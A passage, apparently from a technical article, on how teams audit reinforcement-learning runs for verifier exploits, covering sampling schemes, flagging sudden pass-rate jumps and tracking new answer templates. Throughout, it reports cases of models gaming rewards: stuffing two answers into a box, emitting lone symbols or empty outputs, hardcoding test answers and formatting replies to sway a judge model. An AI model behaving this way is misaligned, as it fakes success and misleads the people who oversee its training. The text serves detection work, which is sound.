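Suppose reviewers have time for about 300 rollouts and read 37 complete groups, or 296 rollouts. By this measure, that is equivalent to reading 63 independent rollouts. If 1% of rollouts contain an exploit, the chance of finding at least one drops from 95% to roughly 50%. The exact figure depends on how the exploits cluster, which a single correlation doesn't fully describe.

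The 0.53 correlation is only an illustration, because it covers all verifier errors, including rejections of correct answers. Xin also warns that part of it may come from some problems being harder than others. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.59 for miscellaneous symbolic expressions. It was 0.66 overall in a smaller, unfinished sample from a larger model.

The correlation between rollouts on the same problem could take almost any value for an exploit. If the policy tries a trick on 1% of its rollouts whatever the problem, the correlation is near zero, and reading a whole group is as informative as reading the same number of rollouts from different problems. If the trick works on only a few problems and the policy uses it every time there, the correlation is near 1, and reading the other seven rollouts in a group adds almost nothing to reading the first. A team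 looking for an unknown exploit can't tell which case it faces, so the safer plan is to read one rewarded rollout per problem and the rest of the group only if something looks wrong.

Reading one rewarded rollout per problem distorts the count, because a problem with a single rewarded rollout gets as much attention as one with eight. Reviewers can estimate the base rate by multiplying each result by the number of rewarded rollouts in its group. The distortion probably helps reviewers find exploits, because a lone rewarded rollout carries the most weight in the update.

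### Catching an exploit while it grows

So far the base rate has stood still. During training an exploit that pays will spread, and repeated small audits can take advantage of that. Suppose reviewers read 50 rewarded rollouts every 20 steps, and an exploit starts at 0.1% of the rewards and doubles between audits. The chance that every audit up to the $k$-th misses it is the product of the separate chances, so the chance of at least one hit is

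$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1-p_j)^{50}$$

| Audit | Exploit's share of rewards | Chance of a hit by now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 53% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 79% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 96% |

By the sixth audit, the reviewers have read 300 rollouts. If they had read all 300 at the first audit, they would have had only a 26% chance of finding the exploit. If they recognize 70% of exploits, their chance is 89% by the sixth audit and 99% by the seventh.

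Larger, less frequent audits are slightly more likely to catch this exploit eventually, but they tend to catch it later. Later readings are more likely to find it because it is more common by then. With 100 readings every 40 steps, starting at the second audit in the table, the chance of a hit by the time the exploit's share reaches 3.2% rises to 99%, but the chance of a hit by the time it reaches 1.6% falls from 79% to 63%.

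Even on the quicker schedule, a run that rewards 1,000 rollouts at each step will have rewarded about 900 exploits by the sixth audit.

Real exploits may spread much faster than the steady doubling assumed for convenience. In the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues, the loose tolerance rule reached nearly every wrong rollout in only about 50 steps, enough time for two audits if one takes place every 20 steps. Reviewers would hardly have needed a large sample, since the policies initially got only about a fifth of the answers right. When an exploit spreads that fast, how late it is discovered depends on the gap between audits, and reading more rollouts at each audit barely helps.

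### Reading some rollouts more heavily than others

Auditors who sample purely at random mostly read rollouts that are unlikely to have anything wrong with them. In stratified sampling, they divide the rewarded rollouts into groups called strata and read a larger share of some groups than of others. For a mathematics run, obvious ways to divide the rollouts are by the rule that accepted the answer, the difficulty of the problem and the level of the reward.

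Sampling by which part of the verifier accepted an answer is the easiest to justify. Huang and colleagues trained some policies with a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model reconsidered every answer that the rules had rejected. In tests before training, on one training dataset, about 30% of the answers the model accepted were wrong, compared with less than 1% of those the rules accepted. The hybrid still had a precision above 98%, because most of the accepted answers came from the rules. A random sample would therefore contain few of the model's acceptances, even though they probably included most of the false positives.

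Suppose the rules accepted 95,000 rollouts and a fallback model accepted another 5,000. Reviewers read 200 from each and find 1 exploit in the first sample and 20 in the second. Dividing 21 hits by 400 readings gives about 5%, which is badly wrong, because half of the readings came from a twentieth of the pool. Weighting each stratum by its size gives

$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{200} + 0.05 \times \frac{20}{200} = 0.00975$$

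or about 1%. That corresponds to 975 exploits, of which an estimated 475 are among the rollouts that looked safe.

The estimate of 475 exploits in the large stratum is based on a single exploit found in 200 readings. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, so the stratum could hold anywhere from a dozen exploits to 2,600. The overall estimate is hardly more precise than 400 purely random readings would have given. But random readings would have produced only about four exploits, and the 21 in this sample are a much better basis for working out what the policy is doing. A team that mainly wanted the base rate should have put more of its readings into the large stratum.

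Dividing by difficulty follows from the earlier table, where the wrong share of the rewards climbs as accuracy falls. Difficulty should come from a source that the exploit can't change, such as pass rates measured before training. If reviewers used current pass rates, a hard problem that the policy had learned to exploit would look easy and drop out of the stratum they read most. (A sudden jump in a problem's pass rate is a separate reason to read it.)

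Testing the base model's solutions before training may be a better guide than task difficulty to where false positives will appear. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the base model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted false positives during training quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks it flagged as leaky, the share of false positives was about 44 percentage points higher than on clean ones. A mathematics team could try the same with a strict second verifier, if that verifier is accurate enough for its disagreements with the first to be informative.

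Reward level matters when a run gives partial credit. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to disprove false statements. Each statement was a real theorem with one assumption removed, and a correct answer was an object that satisfied the remaining assumptions but violated the conclusion. In one version of the reward, an answer that satisfied the assumptions but did not violate the conclusion earned 0.35, while giving up brought a penalty of 0.20. The model trained with this reward gave up on only 2% of the test statements, compared with 10% for a model trained without partial credit.

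The side effect appeared on true theorems, which cannot be disproved. The partial-credit model identified 34% of them as true, compared with 65% for the other model. The two models produced valid counterexamples equally often, so someone who read only full-reward rollouts would have seen good counterexamples from both and missed the habit one model had learned from partial credit.

### Why some unrewarded rollouts belong in the sample

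Including rejected rollouts in the sample keeps the verdict hidden from reviewers and supplies the rate $\rho^-$ that the conversion formula needs. That rate can be large. *TinyV*, as quoted by Gupta and Joshi, found that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

Rejected rollouts also show whether an odd feature is associated with the reward. Suppose 10% of the rewarded rollouts end by restating the answer in three different forms. If 10% of the rejected rollouts for the same problems do so too, the habit isn't raising the reward by itself, but if only 1% do, it is worth a closer look. The feature may still just accompany correct work, as "Certainly" did in the arithmetic runs, so the comparison can't show that the feature caused the reward.

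Failed attempts at an exploit can also give early warning. A policy that puts two candidate answers in the box will sometimes put them in an order the verifier rejects. A reviewer who sees this among the rejected rollouts has found the exploit before it regularly earns reward.

Automated checks that report only average reward can also miss errors that cancel out, which counting false positives and false negatives separately would reveal. Huang and colleagues ran the verifier xVerify through a full training run and found that its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. But an average gap is the difference between false positives and false negatives, so a verifier that wrongly rewarded 3% of the rollouts and wrongly rejected another 3% would show no gap.

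### An audit of 177 counterexamples

Zouak and colleagues published a human audit that samples by verdict in this way. Each of their false statements comes with its own short Python program, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tests whether a proposed counterexample works. They inspected the programs' verdicts rather than the code because training depends only on the verdicts. Judging the code would also have been slow and subjective, since many of the programs use theoretically incomplete shortcuts that give correct results in practice.

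They took 177 counterexamples that their trained models had proposed for held-out statements. The programs had accepted 101 and rejected 76. A team member with graduate-level training in the subjects judged each one independently of the program's verdict.

| Program's verdict | Read | Verdict confirmed | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
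| Rejected | 76 | 74 | 2.6% | 0.3% to 9.2% |

The intervals here are exact binomial intervals, which treat the readings as independent. Several models answered the same 201 test statements, so some of the 177 counterexamples may concern the same statement, which would make the true uncertainty somewhat larger. According to the paper, 177 decisions bound the error rate only coarsely.

Two of the four disputed cases were wrongly accepted counterexamples. One met the assumptions without breaking the conclusion, and the other described a badly formed field (an algebraic structure). The other two cases were wrongly rejected answers. One was valid but followed a misleading hint about which Python object to use. In the other, the statement was still true without its assumption, and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample exists. The paper does not attribute any of the four cases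 to an incorrect checking program. That is hard to reconcile with the first wrong acceptance, because the program's only purpose was to test whether the conclusion failed.

Zouak and colleagues found no evidence of reward hacking. With 101 accepted answers, the audit had a 95% chance of including an example of any exploit present in 3% of the accepted pool, and a 64% chance for one present in 1%. A widespread exploit would very likely have appeared in the sample, but a new one that was still rare could easily have been missed. Coverage was thinner within subjects. Only 8 of the 101 answers came from real analysis, so an exploit confined to that subject would have had to be present in about 31% of its accepted answers to have the same 95% chance of appearing.

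The sample also came from finished models answering new statements, and 31 of the 177 answers came from models that had only gone through supervised training. It therefore provides little evidence about tricks tied to particular training problems, or about ones that appeared during the run and later faded. The design is sound for estimating how often the programs misjudge a trained model's work, and a second reader would have been the most useful addition.

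### Estimating rates too low to sample

If one rollout in 100,000 contains an exploit, auditors reading at random would need to read about 300,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Importance sampling avoids this by deliberately generating exploits, then correcting for how rarely the policy would have generated them. This correction is an extreme form of the weighting used in stratified sampling.

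The method draws the opening of a rollout from some other source that favors exploits, and the policy writes the rest. Let $P(y_i)$ be the probability that the policy would have written opening $y_i$ itself, and $Q(y_i)$ the probability that the other source writes it. Let $E_i$ be 1 if the finished rollout is an exploit and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

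Suppose the policy begins with a certain opening once in 100,000 rollouts, the other source uses it once in 10, and half of the rollouts with that opening turn into exploits. Among 200 samples from the other source, about 20 have the opening and 10 are exploits. Each exploit is weighted by 0.0001, the ratio of the two frequencies, so the estimated exploit rate is 0.001 divided by 200, or 5 in a million. An auditor reading the policy's rollouts at random would need to read about 600,000 to have a good chance of finding one such exploit.

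The example works because the source covers the only route to the exploit. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested the method where the source didn't cover every route. Its researchers planted 26 kinds of loophole in coding problems and used supervised training to teach a 20-billion-parameter model to exploit some of them. To get the openings, they trained a copy of the model on solutions that used exploits, with the reasoning left out, then took the first words of the reasoning that the copy produced. They compared the method's estimates with exploit rates measured directly from up to 64 attempts per problem.

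| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Later ones were too high, and one is above 100% because the formula allows the weights to add up to more than 1. In theory, the method is right on average as long as the other source can produce every opening that the policy can. But if that source rarely produces the policy's most likely routes to an exploit, the estimate is nearly always too low and, very occasionally, far too high.

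EleutherAI identified the routes to exploits that it had missed. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits that occurred naturally contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that got past the checks. The borrowed openings steered it toward deliberate cheating, which was still rare. The same problem would probably arise in mathematics, since a policy can produce an answer within a verifier's tolerance, or match a wrong reference answer, without any plan to do so.

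The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Using the slope over the first few checkpoints, the researchers separated all 6 cases in which an exploit later passed a 10% rate from all 10 in which it did not. They consider the task too easy, because it mostly meant distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't, and they haven't tried the method in a reinforcement learning run. The method also needs examples of an exploit to train the copy on, so it would be best suited to watching for an exploit that reviewers have already found in an earlier run.

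## Sampling problems whose pass rate suddenly jumps

Auditors can also choose which rollouts to read by tracking each problem's pass rate through the run. A policy may go from failing a hard problem on nearly every attempt to passing on nearly every attempt once it finds an exploit, so problems whose pass rate jumps this way are good ones to check.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 problems, each gets eight rollouts at a time, and the policy passes half of all rollouts. An exploit then takes 50 of the problems from no passes to eight out of eight. The average reward rises by half a percentage point, which is too little to notice on a noisy curve. About 1% of the rewarded rollouts now use the exploit, so an auditor sampling them at random would have to read about 300 to be fairly sure of finding it, whereas a list of problems whose pass rate jumped would include all 50.

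No published run appears to have used such a list to choose which rollouts people read, so the case for the method rests on arithmetic and on experiments done for other purposes.

### Keeping the record

A visit is a training step at which a given problem comes up. At every visit, the team stores the number of rollouts, the number of passes, the verifier version and the rollouts themselves. With eight rollouts per visit, a simple rule is to flag any problem that goes from at most one pass to at least seven at the next visit. The reviewer then compares rewarded rollouts from the two visits to see what changed. If the earlier visit has no rewarded rollout, the reviewer can use one from further back, or a rejected attempt.

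Some teams already keep part of this record to save computing time. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) stores a history of each problem's pass rate and permanently drops problems that reach 0.9. *SRPO* (2025) records every reward during a pass through the data and keeps the problems that the policy always failed, which are the ones whose pass rates could later jump. Dropping problems that the policy passes makes auditing harder, because an exploited problem may leave training right after its jump, with no later visit to confirm the change.

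The number of steps between visits to the same problem depends on the size of the training set. At 256 problems per step, a run goes through a set of 10,000 about every 39 steps, or roughly 26 times in 1,000 steps. A fast exploit can become common between two visits to the same problem. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers secretly rewarded a small model for using the word "silver", and the share of outputs containing the word rose from almost zero to about half in roughly 20 steps.

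Some evidence suggests that comparing early and late rollouts helps. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model planted biases, such as a preference for self-praise, and trained policies against it. They argue that a single response may look fine and that the shortcut shows only when responses are compared across training. Language-model agents that could search the whole log detected the exploit in all six runs, while two monitors that examined one step at a time each missed it in three. The agents also had better tools, so the comparison over time may explain only part of their advantage.

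### How many flags are noise

Eight rollouts give a rough estimate of a pass rate. If the true rate is one half and stays there, the chance of at most one pass is 9/256, and the chance of at least seven is the same. The chance of a low visit followed by a high one is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1+8}{2^8}\right)^2 \approx 0.0012$$

Among 10,000 problems with a true pass rate of one half, about 12 will be flagged at each pair of visits although nothing has changed. False flags are most likely at this pass rate. For a problem with a true pass rate of 10%, the chance of a false flag is below one in a million.

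With 16 rollouts, the matching rule is a rise from at most 2 passes to at least 14, and the expected number of false flags falls to about 0.04. Pooling earlier visits works nearly as well and avoids the large amount of extra compute needed to double the rollouts. If the reviewer requires at most 3 passes in the previous three visits combined (24 rollouts) and at least 7 of 8 in the newest, the expected number of false flags is about 0.05.

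| Rule | False flags per 10,000 problems at one half | Chance of flagging a rise from 2% to 98% | Chance of flagging a rise from 5% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 of 8, then at least 7 of 8 | 12 | 98% | 47% |
| At most 2 of 16, then at least 14 of 16 | 0.04 | 99% | 34% |
| At most 3 of 24 over three visits, then at least 7 of 8 | 0.05 | 99% | 49% |

All three rules catch a near-total takeover, but they miss more than half of the problems on which the exploit works only 80% of the time.

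Scores often change between measurements even when the model stays the same. *ThinkPrior* (2026) scored 250 mathematics problems twice with the same model, verifier and settings, using 16 rollouts each time. Only 119 got the same score both times, which the paper describes as consistent with sampling variation.

Pooling has its own difficulty, because the policy changes between visits and old results go stale. A common remedy is to give them less weight. Let a visit produce $s$ passes in $k$ rollouts, and let $\lambda$ be a number between 0 and 1. Two running counts, both starting at 1, then change as follows:

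$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + s, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta + (k-s)$$

The estimated pass rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and three successive visits that yield 0, 1 and 0 passes, each out of 8, the estimate is 4.4%. Even allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, the chance of seven or more passes at the next visit is about 1 in 50,000.

*Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) use counts of this kind to make training more efficient. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts the memory to how much the policy has changed.

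These estimates can be poor. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2025 method's predictions were off by about 0.40 on average throughout a mathematics run, although some of that error comes from randomness the method adds by design. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, had a much smaller error. The filter tracks the log-odds of passing each problem. After each policy update, its uncertainty about every problem grows by an amount that depends on the size of the update.

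Zhu and colleagues use the filter to choose training problems, but an auditor could use it to rank jumps. Let $\nu$ be the difference between the observed and predicted log-odds, $P$ the variance of the prediction and $R$ the variance due to the limited number of rollouts. The ranking would use

$$z = \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{P+R}}$$

A rise soon after small updates would then rank above an equal rise after large ones, when pass rates are expected to move anyway.

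A run with 10,000 problems and 25 pairs of visits to each makes 250,000 comparisons, so the simple eight-rollout rule could produce about 300 false flags. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5%, each comparison's chance of a false flag could be no more than 0.0000002. Even a move from 0 of 8 to 8 of 8 has a chance of 0.000015 when the true pass rate is one half, so no single pair of eight-rollout visits could meet that threshold.

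An audit doesn't need to be that strict, because a false flag only means some extra reading. It is better to limit the share of flags that are false. If one pair of visits produces 60 flags and noise explains at most about 12, the pass rates of most flagged problems really did change. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cutoff so that the expected share of false flags stays below a chosen level.

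Neither correction helps with changes that are real but harmless. If 10,000 problems improve from a true rate of 30% to 70% between visits, the eight-rollout rule flags about 650 of them. Problems also change difficulty often. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), which sorts problems by how much the policy can learn from them, a large fraction changed category between steps 500 and 1,000. The list will usually be too long to read in full, so reviewers should start with problems that were near zero for several visits.

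### What else makes a pass rate jump

A policy's pass rate can jump suddenly when it learns a real skill, as well as when it finds an exploit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles in a notation they had invented. The starting model had solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After a warm-up that gave partial credit, the policy solved fewer than 1% of them for about 450 steps, then abruptly climbed to nearly 100%.

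*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such jumps. When a model trains on easy and hard problems together, the easy ones keep improving abilities that the hard ones also need. Reward on the hard problems stays near zero for a long time, then rises within a few iterations. If that is right, pass rates on problems that need the same technique should tend to jump together, so a cluster of jumps is not in itself suspicious.

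Auditors can learn more from what the problems in the cluster have in common. If pass rates jump on ten counting problems and the new rollouts all use inclusion–exclusion correctly, the policy has probably learned inclusion–exclusion. If they jump together on a counting problem, an integral and a geometry problem, and the new rollouts all put two values in the final box, the trick that raised the pass rates is unrelated to the mathematics.

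Experiments in coding give some support for looking across unrelated problems. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) logged 325 training runs and labeled each rollout as correct, a hack or something else. They used these logs to fit a simulator that estimates how much rewarding a hack on one problem increases hacking on others. The three problems with the strongest estimated effect were different programming tasks, but the example rollouts all used shortcuts or hardcoded answers. In runs where the policy could see some of the tests, hardcoding was rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed those tests, but hardcoding eventually dominated. The effects are only estimates, but training orders that the team chose using the simulator delayed hacking in real runs.

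A device shared by several solutions can also be a legitimate technique, so the reviewer has to check whether it is valid. Readers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's Lean proofs initially mistook the device used to solve 13 extra Putnam problems for a skill.

A changed verifier is the easiest alternative explanation for a jump to rule out. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares four verifiers on one model's rollouts for the same set of competition problems. The number of problems at each score from 0 to 8 depended on the verifier, and one of the four could lose an exponent while parsing an answer. If a team replaces or updates the verifier during a run, many pass rates may jump at once without any change in the policy. Running the new verifier on rollouts stored before the change will show this without anyone having to read them. The same check works for a corrected reference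 answer.

The effect of repeated exposure is harder to distinguish from learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a model on the same mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. After the fifth epoch, the model's success rate on those problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, but its accuracy on other problems stayed at about 72%, so it was not getting better at mathematics in general. Such a rise is usually gradual, but it could push some problems over the threshold for flagging.

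Training repeatedly on one problem can also make the output strange. The model in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) eventually mixed the correct solution to its only training problem with meaningless text, yet still wrote normal solutions to test problems and scored 74% on MATH-500. If the odd text appears on one much-repeated problem and the solution is still right, overexposure is the likelier explanation, though a reviewer who saw only the training rollout might suspect an exploit. Giving the policy the same problem with new numbers can show whether it has memorized the answer.

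A large gap between training and test results is more concerning. One run in *ThinkPrior* had a training pass rate of 0.748, but its accuracy was 0.024 on MATH-500 and 0.006 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Memorization alone would not normally destroy the ability to do grade-school arithmetic. The policy may have found an exploit, or the way it writes its answers may have broken down on the tests. Reading a few rollouts from both training and the tests should show which is more likely.

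Many of the flagged problems will probably have wrong reference answers. The pass rate on such a problem usually starts near zero and can jump only if the policy starts to produce that wrong answer. Reviewers should therefore check the reference answer of any problem whose pass rate jumps when other problems' pass rates do not.

### A jump in a whole evaluation

The clearest published example of a jump followed by reading the outputs comes from question answering and concerns a whole evaluation. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, one of which trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o set the reward by comparing each answer with a reference answer. It also scored SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which was held out of training. The run's judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed at about 5% for roughly 400 steps,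 then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95% over the same period. None of the other 15 runs did anything similar.

Su then checked whether the responses to 150 SimpleQA questions contained the reference answer or its main words. At the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference. The post's summary gives 6.7% as the share of "correct" responses that contained it, but in the results table it is the share of all responses. The table also shows that 85% of the responses judged correct lacked the reference, so about 15% had it. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy in this check is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

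Five repeat gradings of the same responses gave nearly identical scores, so chance did not explain the result. Reading the outputs showed that the policy had started to raise its scores by writing long answers with headings, bullet points and invented sections titled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add similar structure to other models' responses without changing the answers. Their judged accuracy rose by about 7 to 13 percentage points. The suspect model's score rose by 10 points on SimpleQA but fell by 4 on HotpotQA. The drop suggests that the model was already using a style the judge favored. When a different model did the reformatting, the suspect model's score fell slightly on both benchmarks. The experiment is strong evidence that GPT-4o favored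 the formatting, although some of the gain could have come from unintended changes to the answers.

In the mathematics run whose reward surged at around iteration 450, the reward curve revealed the exploit without per-problem tracking. Adams, Patankar and Martin similarly report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that their team at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, became suspicious when scores on one software benchmark jumped 20% with no matching rise on others. Reading samples then revealed more exploits beyond the first. Tracking individual problems would be most useful when an exploit affects too few of them to move the average.

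### Exploits that leave no jump

An exploit that spreads slowly may never trigger the rule. In one of the runs by Wang and colleagues, a rewarded format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring outputs. If visits are 39 steps apart, its share rises by less than 3 percentage points between visits. Comparing each visit with a much earlier one would eventually catch such an exploit, but it would also flag every problem the policy had properly learned to solve in the meantime.

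A late start is less of a problem, because a rare exploit can still produce a jump later in the run. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the share of outputs containing it rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100 and was still climbing. More common words reached half of outputs much sooner, but once "Tuesday" began to spread, its growth followed the same pattern.

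Sampling by jumps tends to miss exploits on problems that the policy already passes often. A problem with a true pass rate of 60% has less than a 1% chance of showing one pass or none in eight rollouts, so the rule would almost certainly miss an exploit that raised the rate to 100%. A group in which every rollout passes gives the policy no learning signal, but the policy may still use an exploit on that problem after learning it elsewhere. Once reviewers identify an exploit on a problem whose pass rate jumped, they should also search for it on the problems that the rule didn't select.

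The method also needs at least two visits to each problem, so it doesn't work in a run that uses each problem only once. A team could instead set aside 500 problems and test the policy on them every 40 steps. At 16 rollouts per problem, each test takes 8,000 rollouts. That is about as many as four training steps with 256 problems and eight rollouts per problem, so testing would add roughly 10% to the number of rollouts. Because the policy never trains on the set-aside problems, repeated exposure can't explain a jump in their pass rates. But the tests would miss exploits tied to particular training problems, so they can't replace a record of the training set.

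The logs that Deng and colleagues plan to release could provide a first test of this approach. Researchers could apply a flagging rule that uses only each problem's reward history, then check whether the flagged problems contain more labeled hacks than an equal number drawn at random. The comparison would be most useful early in each run, while hacks are still rare and the average reward has barely changed.

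## Sampling answers whose form is new

When a policy starts putting two candidate answers in the box, it may do so mostly on problems it already passed half the time, so no pass rate rises enough to attract attention. Auditors can watch for such changes by sorting rewarded answers by form, such as one number or two, and reading the first few examples of any new form.

The method makes sense because many verifier faults are triggered by unusual strings. Policies in real runs have earned rewards for a lone brace and for the word "Solution". Gupta and Joshi report that empty outputs made up 88% of the false positives in the experiment where half the runs collapsed.

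*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested a mathematics verifier, deliberately written with several common bugs, on generated completions. The verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong completions. Requiring a clearly marked final answer eliminated 72 of these errors. The other 28 remained until Ray tightened the numerical comparison, and an answer that is only slightly off has no unusual form. Ray chose the mix of bad completions, so a real policy's errors could divide quite differently between these two kinds.

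### Turning answers into templates

A template keeps the shape of an answer and drops its content, so 3/7 and 11/20 both become "fraction". A simple procedure has four steps:

1. Strip spaces, mathematical delimiters and final punctuation from the extracted answer of every paid rollout. Xin found that a trailing period or newline alone can change a verdict, so a policy may learn to leave them out, and that harmless change shouldn't count as a new form.
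2. Replace numbers and variable names with placeholders. An empty answer gets a template of its own.
3. Count each template in every training window, for example every 10,000 paid rollouts.
4. Rank the templates by how much they have grown, and read three rollouts from each of those at the top, on different problems where possible.

If a template occurs $b$ times in the last window and $c$ times in this one, a workable score for the ranking is

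$$\frac{c+1}{b+1}$$

The added ones keep the score finite for a template that has never occurred before.

The ten invented answers below all earned a reward from a verifier with three faults. It allows an error of one part in ten thousand, it accepts a boxed answer if any number in it matches, and it sends whatever it can't parse to a language model that sometimes accepts a lone symbol.

| Extracted answer | Reference answer | Template | Last window | This window | Score |
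|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | integer | 7,100 | 7,050 | 0.99 |
| 17. | 17 | integer | 7,100 | 7,050 | 0.99 |
| 10,001 | 10,000 | integer | 7,100 | 7,050 | 0.99 |
| 3/7 | 3/7 | fraction | 1,300 | 1,290 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3/4 | decimal | 420 | 435 | 1.04 |
| 2√3 | 2√3 | integer times root | 260 | 255 | 0.98 |
| {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | set of integers | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | letter = integer | 0 | 31 | 32 |
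| 4, 9 | 9 | integer, integer | 12 | 60 | 4.7 |
| { | 12 | lone symbol | 0 | 3 | 4.0 |

With a cutoff of 3, the reading list contains the last three templates. Nine readings should be enough to see that "x = 5" is a longer way of writing 5 and that the other two forms are exploits. Only three of the 10,000 rewarded rollouts contain a lone symbol, so a reader sampling at random would need about 6,300 readings for a 95% chance of finding one. The answer 10,001 is also wrong, but its template is the most common, so it is not on the list.

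Recording the template of the reference answer as well makes the ranking more precise. If all 12 pairs in the last window came from problems that ask for two values, and 48 of the 60 pairs in this window came from problems whose stored answer is a single number, then the count for "pair given, single number expected" has risen from 0 to 48 and its score is 49. Such mismatches should be easy to spot in most training data, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers that Xin collected from existing datasets.

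Some new forms will turn up even if the policy hasn't changed. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting unseen species, predicts how many. If 80 templates occurred exactly once among the last 10,000 rewarded answers, about 80 of the next 10,000 will use a template that did not appear in that window. Comparing answers with all earlier windows instead of only the last one lowers this number. Waiting until a template has appeared on three different problems also lowers it, but gives an exploit longer to spread.

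A new form can also spread because it increases reward and still be harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that answered in Chinese to get around a checker that rejected English, and others that appended a box to satisfy the Math-Verify program. These policies were avoiding wrongful rejections. A reader has to check whether the answers are right before treating a new form as an exploit.

### Counting features of the whole rollout

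An exploit aimed at a model-based verifier may be in the text around a normal-looking final answer, and a formal proof has no final answer to turn into a template. Auditors can count other features the same way. The last column below gives rough guesses at the number of harmless hits in a window of 10,000 rewarded rollouts, since no published study of a mathematics run appears to have counted them.

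| Feature | What it can catch | Harmless novelties |
|---|---|---|
| Length class | Empty outputs, heavy padding | A handful, mostly from solutions that gradually lengthen |
| Rare tokens | Stray symbols, a word that the verifier favors | Tens, mostly terms from newly solved problems |
| Repeated phrases | Stock sentences that sway a model-based verifier | Hundreds, because training changes style anyway |
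| Tactics in formal proofs | Commands that get around the intended proof | Tens, as the policy learns new tactics and lemmas |
| Clusters of text embeddings | The same behavior in different words | Perhaps ten clusters, many of them new but valid methods |

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rare-word investigation outside mathematics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. They found that a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality favored the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. They also identified "raccoon" and "troll" as odd words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. In a mathematics run, auditors could make the same comparison within each group of rollouts.

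Phrase counts can also predict outcomes. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) reports that phrases associated with failure, such as "Let's recheck", appeared in about 7% of a small model's late rollouts on grade-school problems. Those rollouts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. An audit would instead look for phrases that predict reward. The study measured success only on training steps later than the ones that supplied the phrases. An audit should also test its phrases on later steps, because some phrases in any batch will predict reward by chance.

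Sampling by new form is difficult because many changes in form are innocent. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO used more of the stock wording of a formatted report than a model trained with the paper's own method. The GRPO model also used connectives such as "This gives" less often than a weaker model did. Such changes would fill a phrase list without indicating any fault in the verifier.

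Counting the tactics in formal proofs (the commands that build a proof step by step) would probably have flagged the unusual Lean commands in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs for review. It would be less useful when a badly translated problem has contradictory assumptions, because a short proof with very common tactics may be enough to solve it.

Embeddings represent texts as vectors, with similar texts close together. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, used them to find misbehavior by coding agents. A language model first summarizes each action without naming the particular codebase, so that actions with the same purpose land together. The tool then maps the summaries onto a plane and estimates how densely each group of agents fills each region. For group $g$ among $K$ groups, the difference at point $p$ is

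$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

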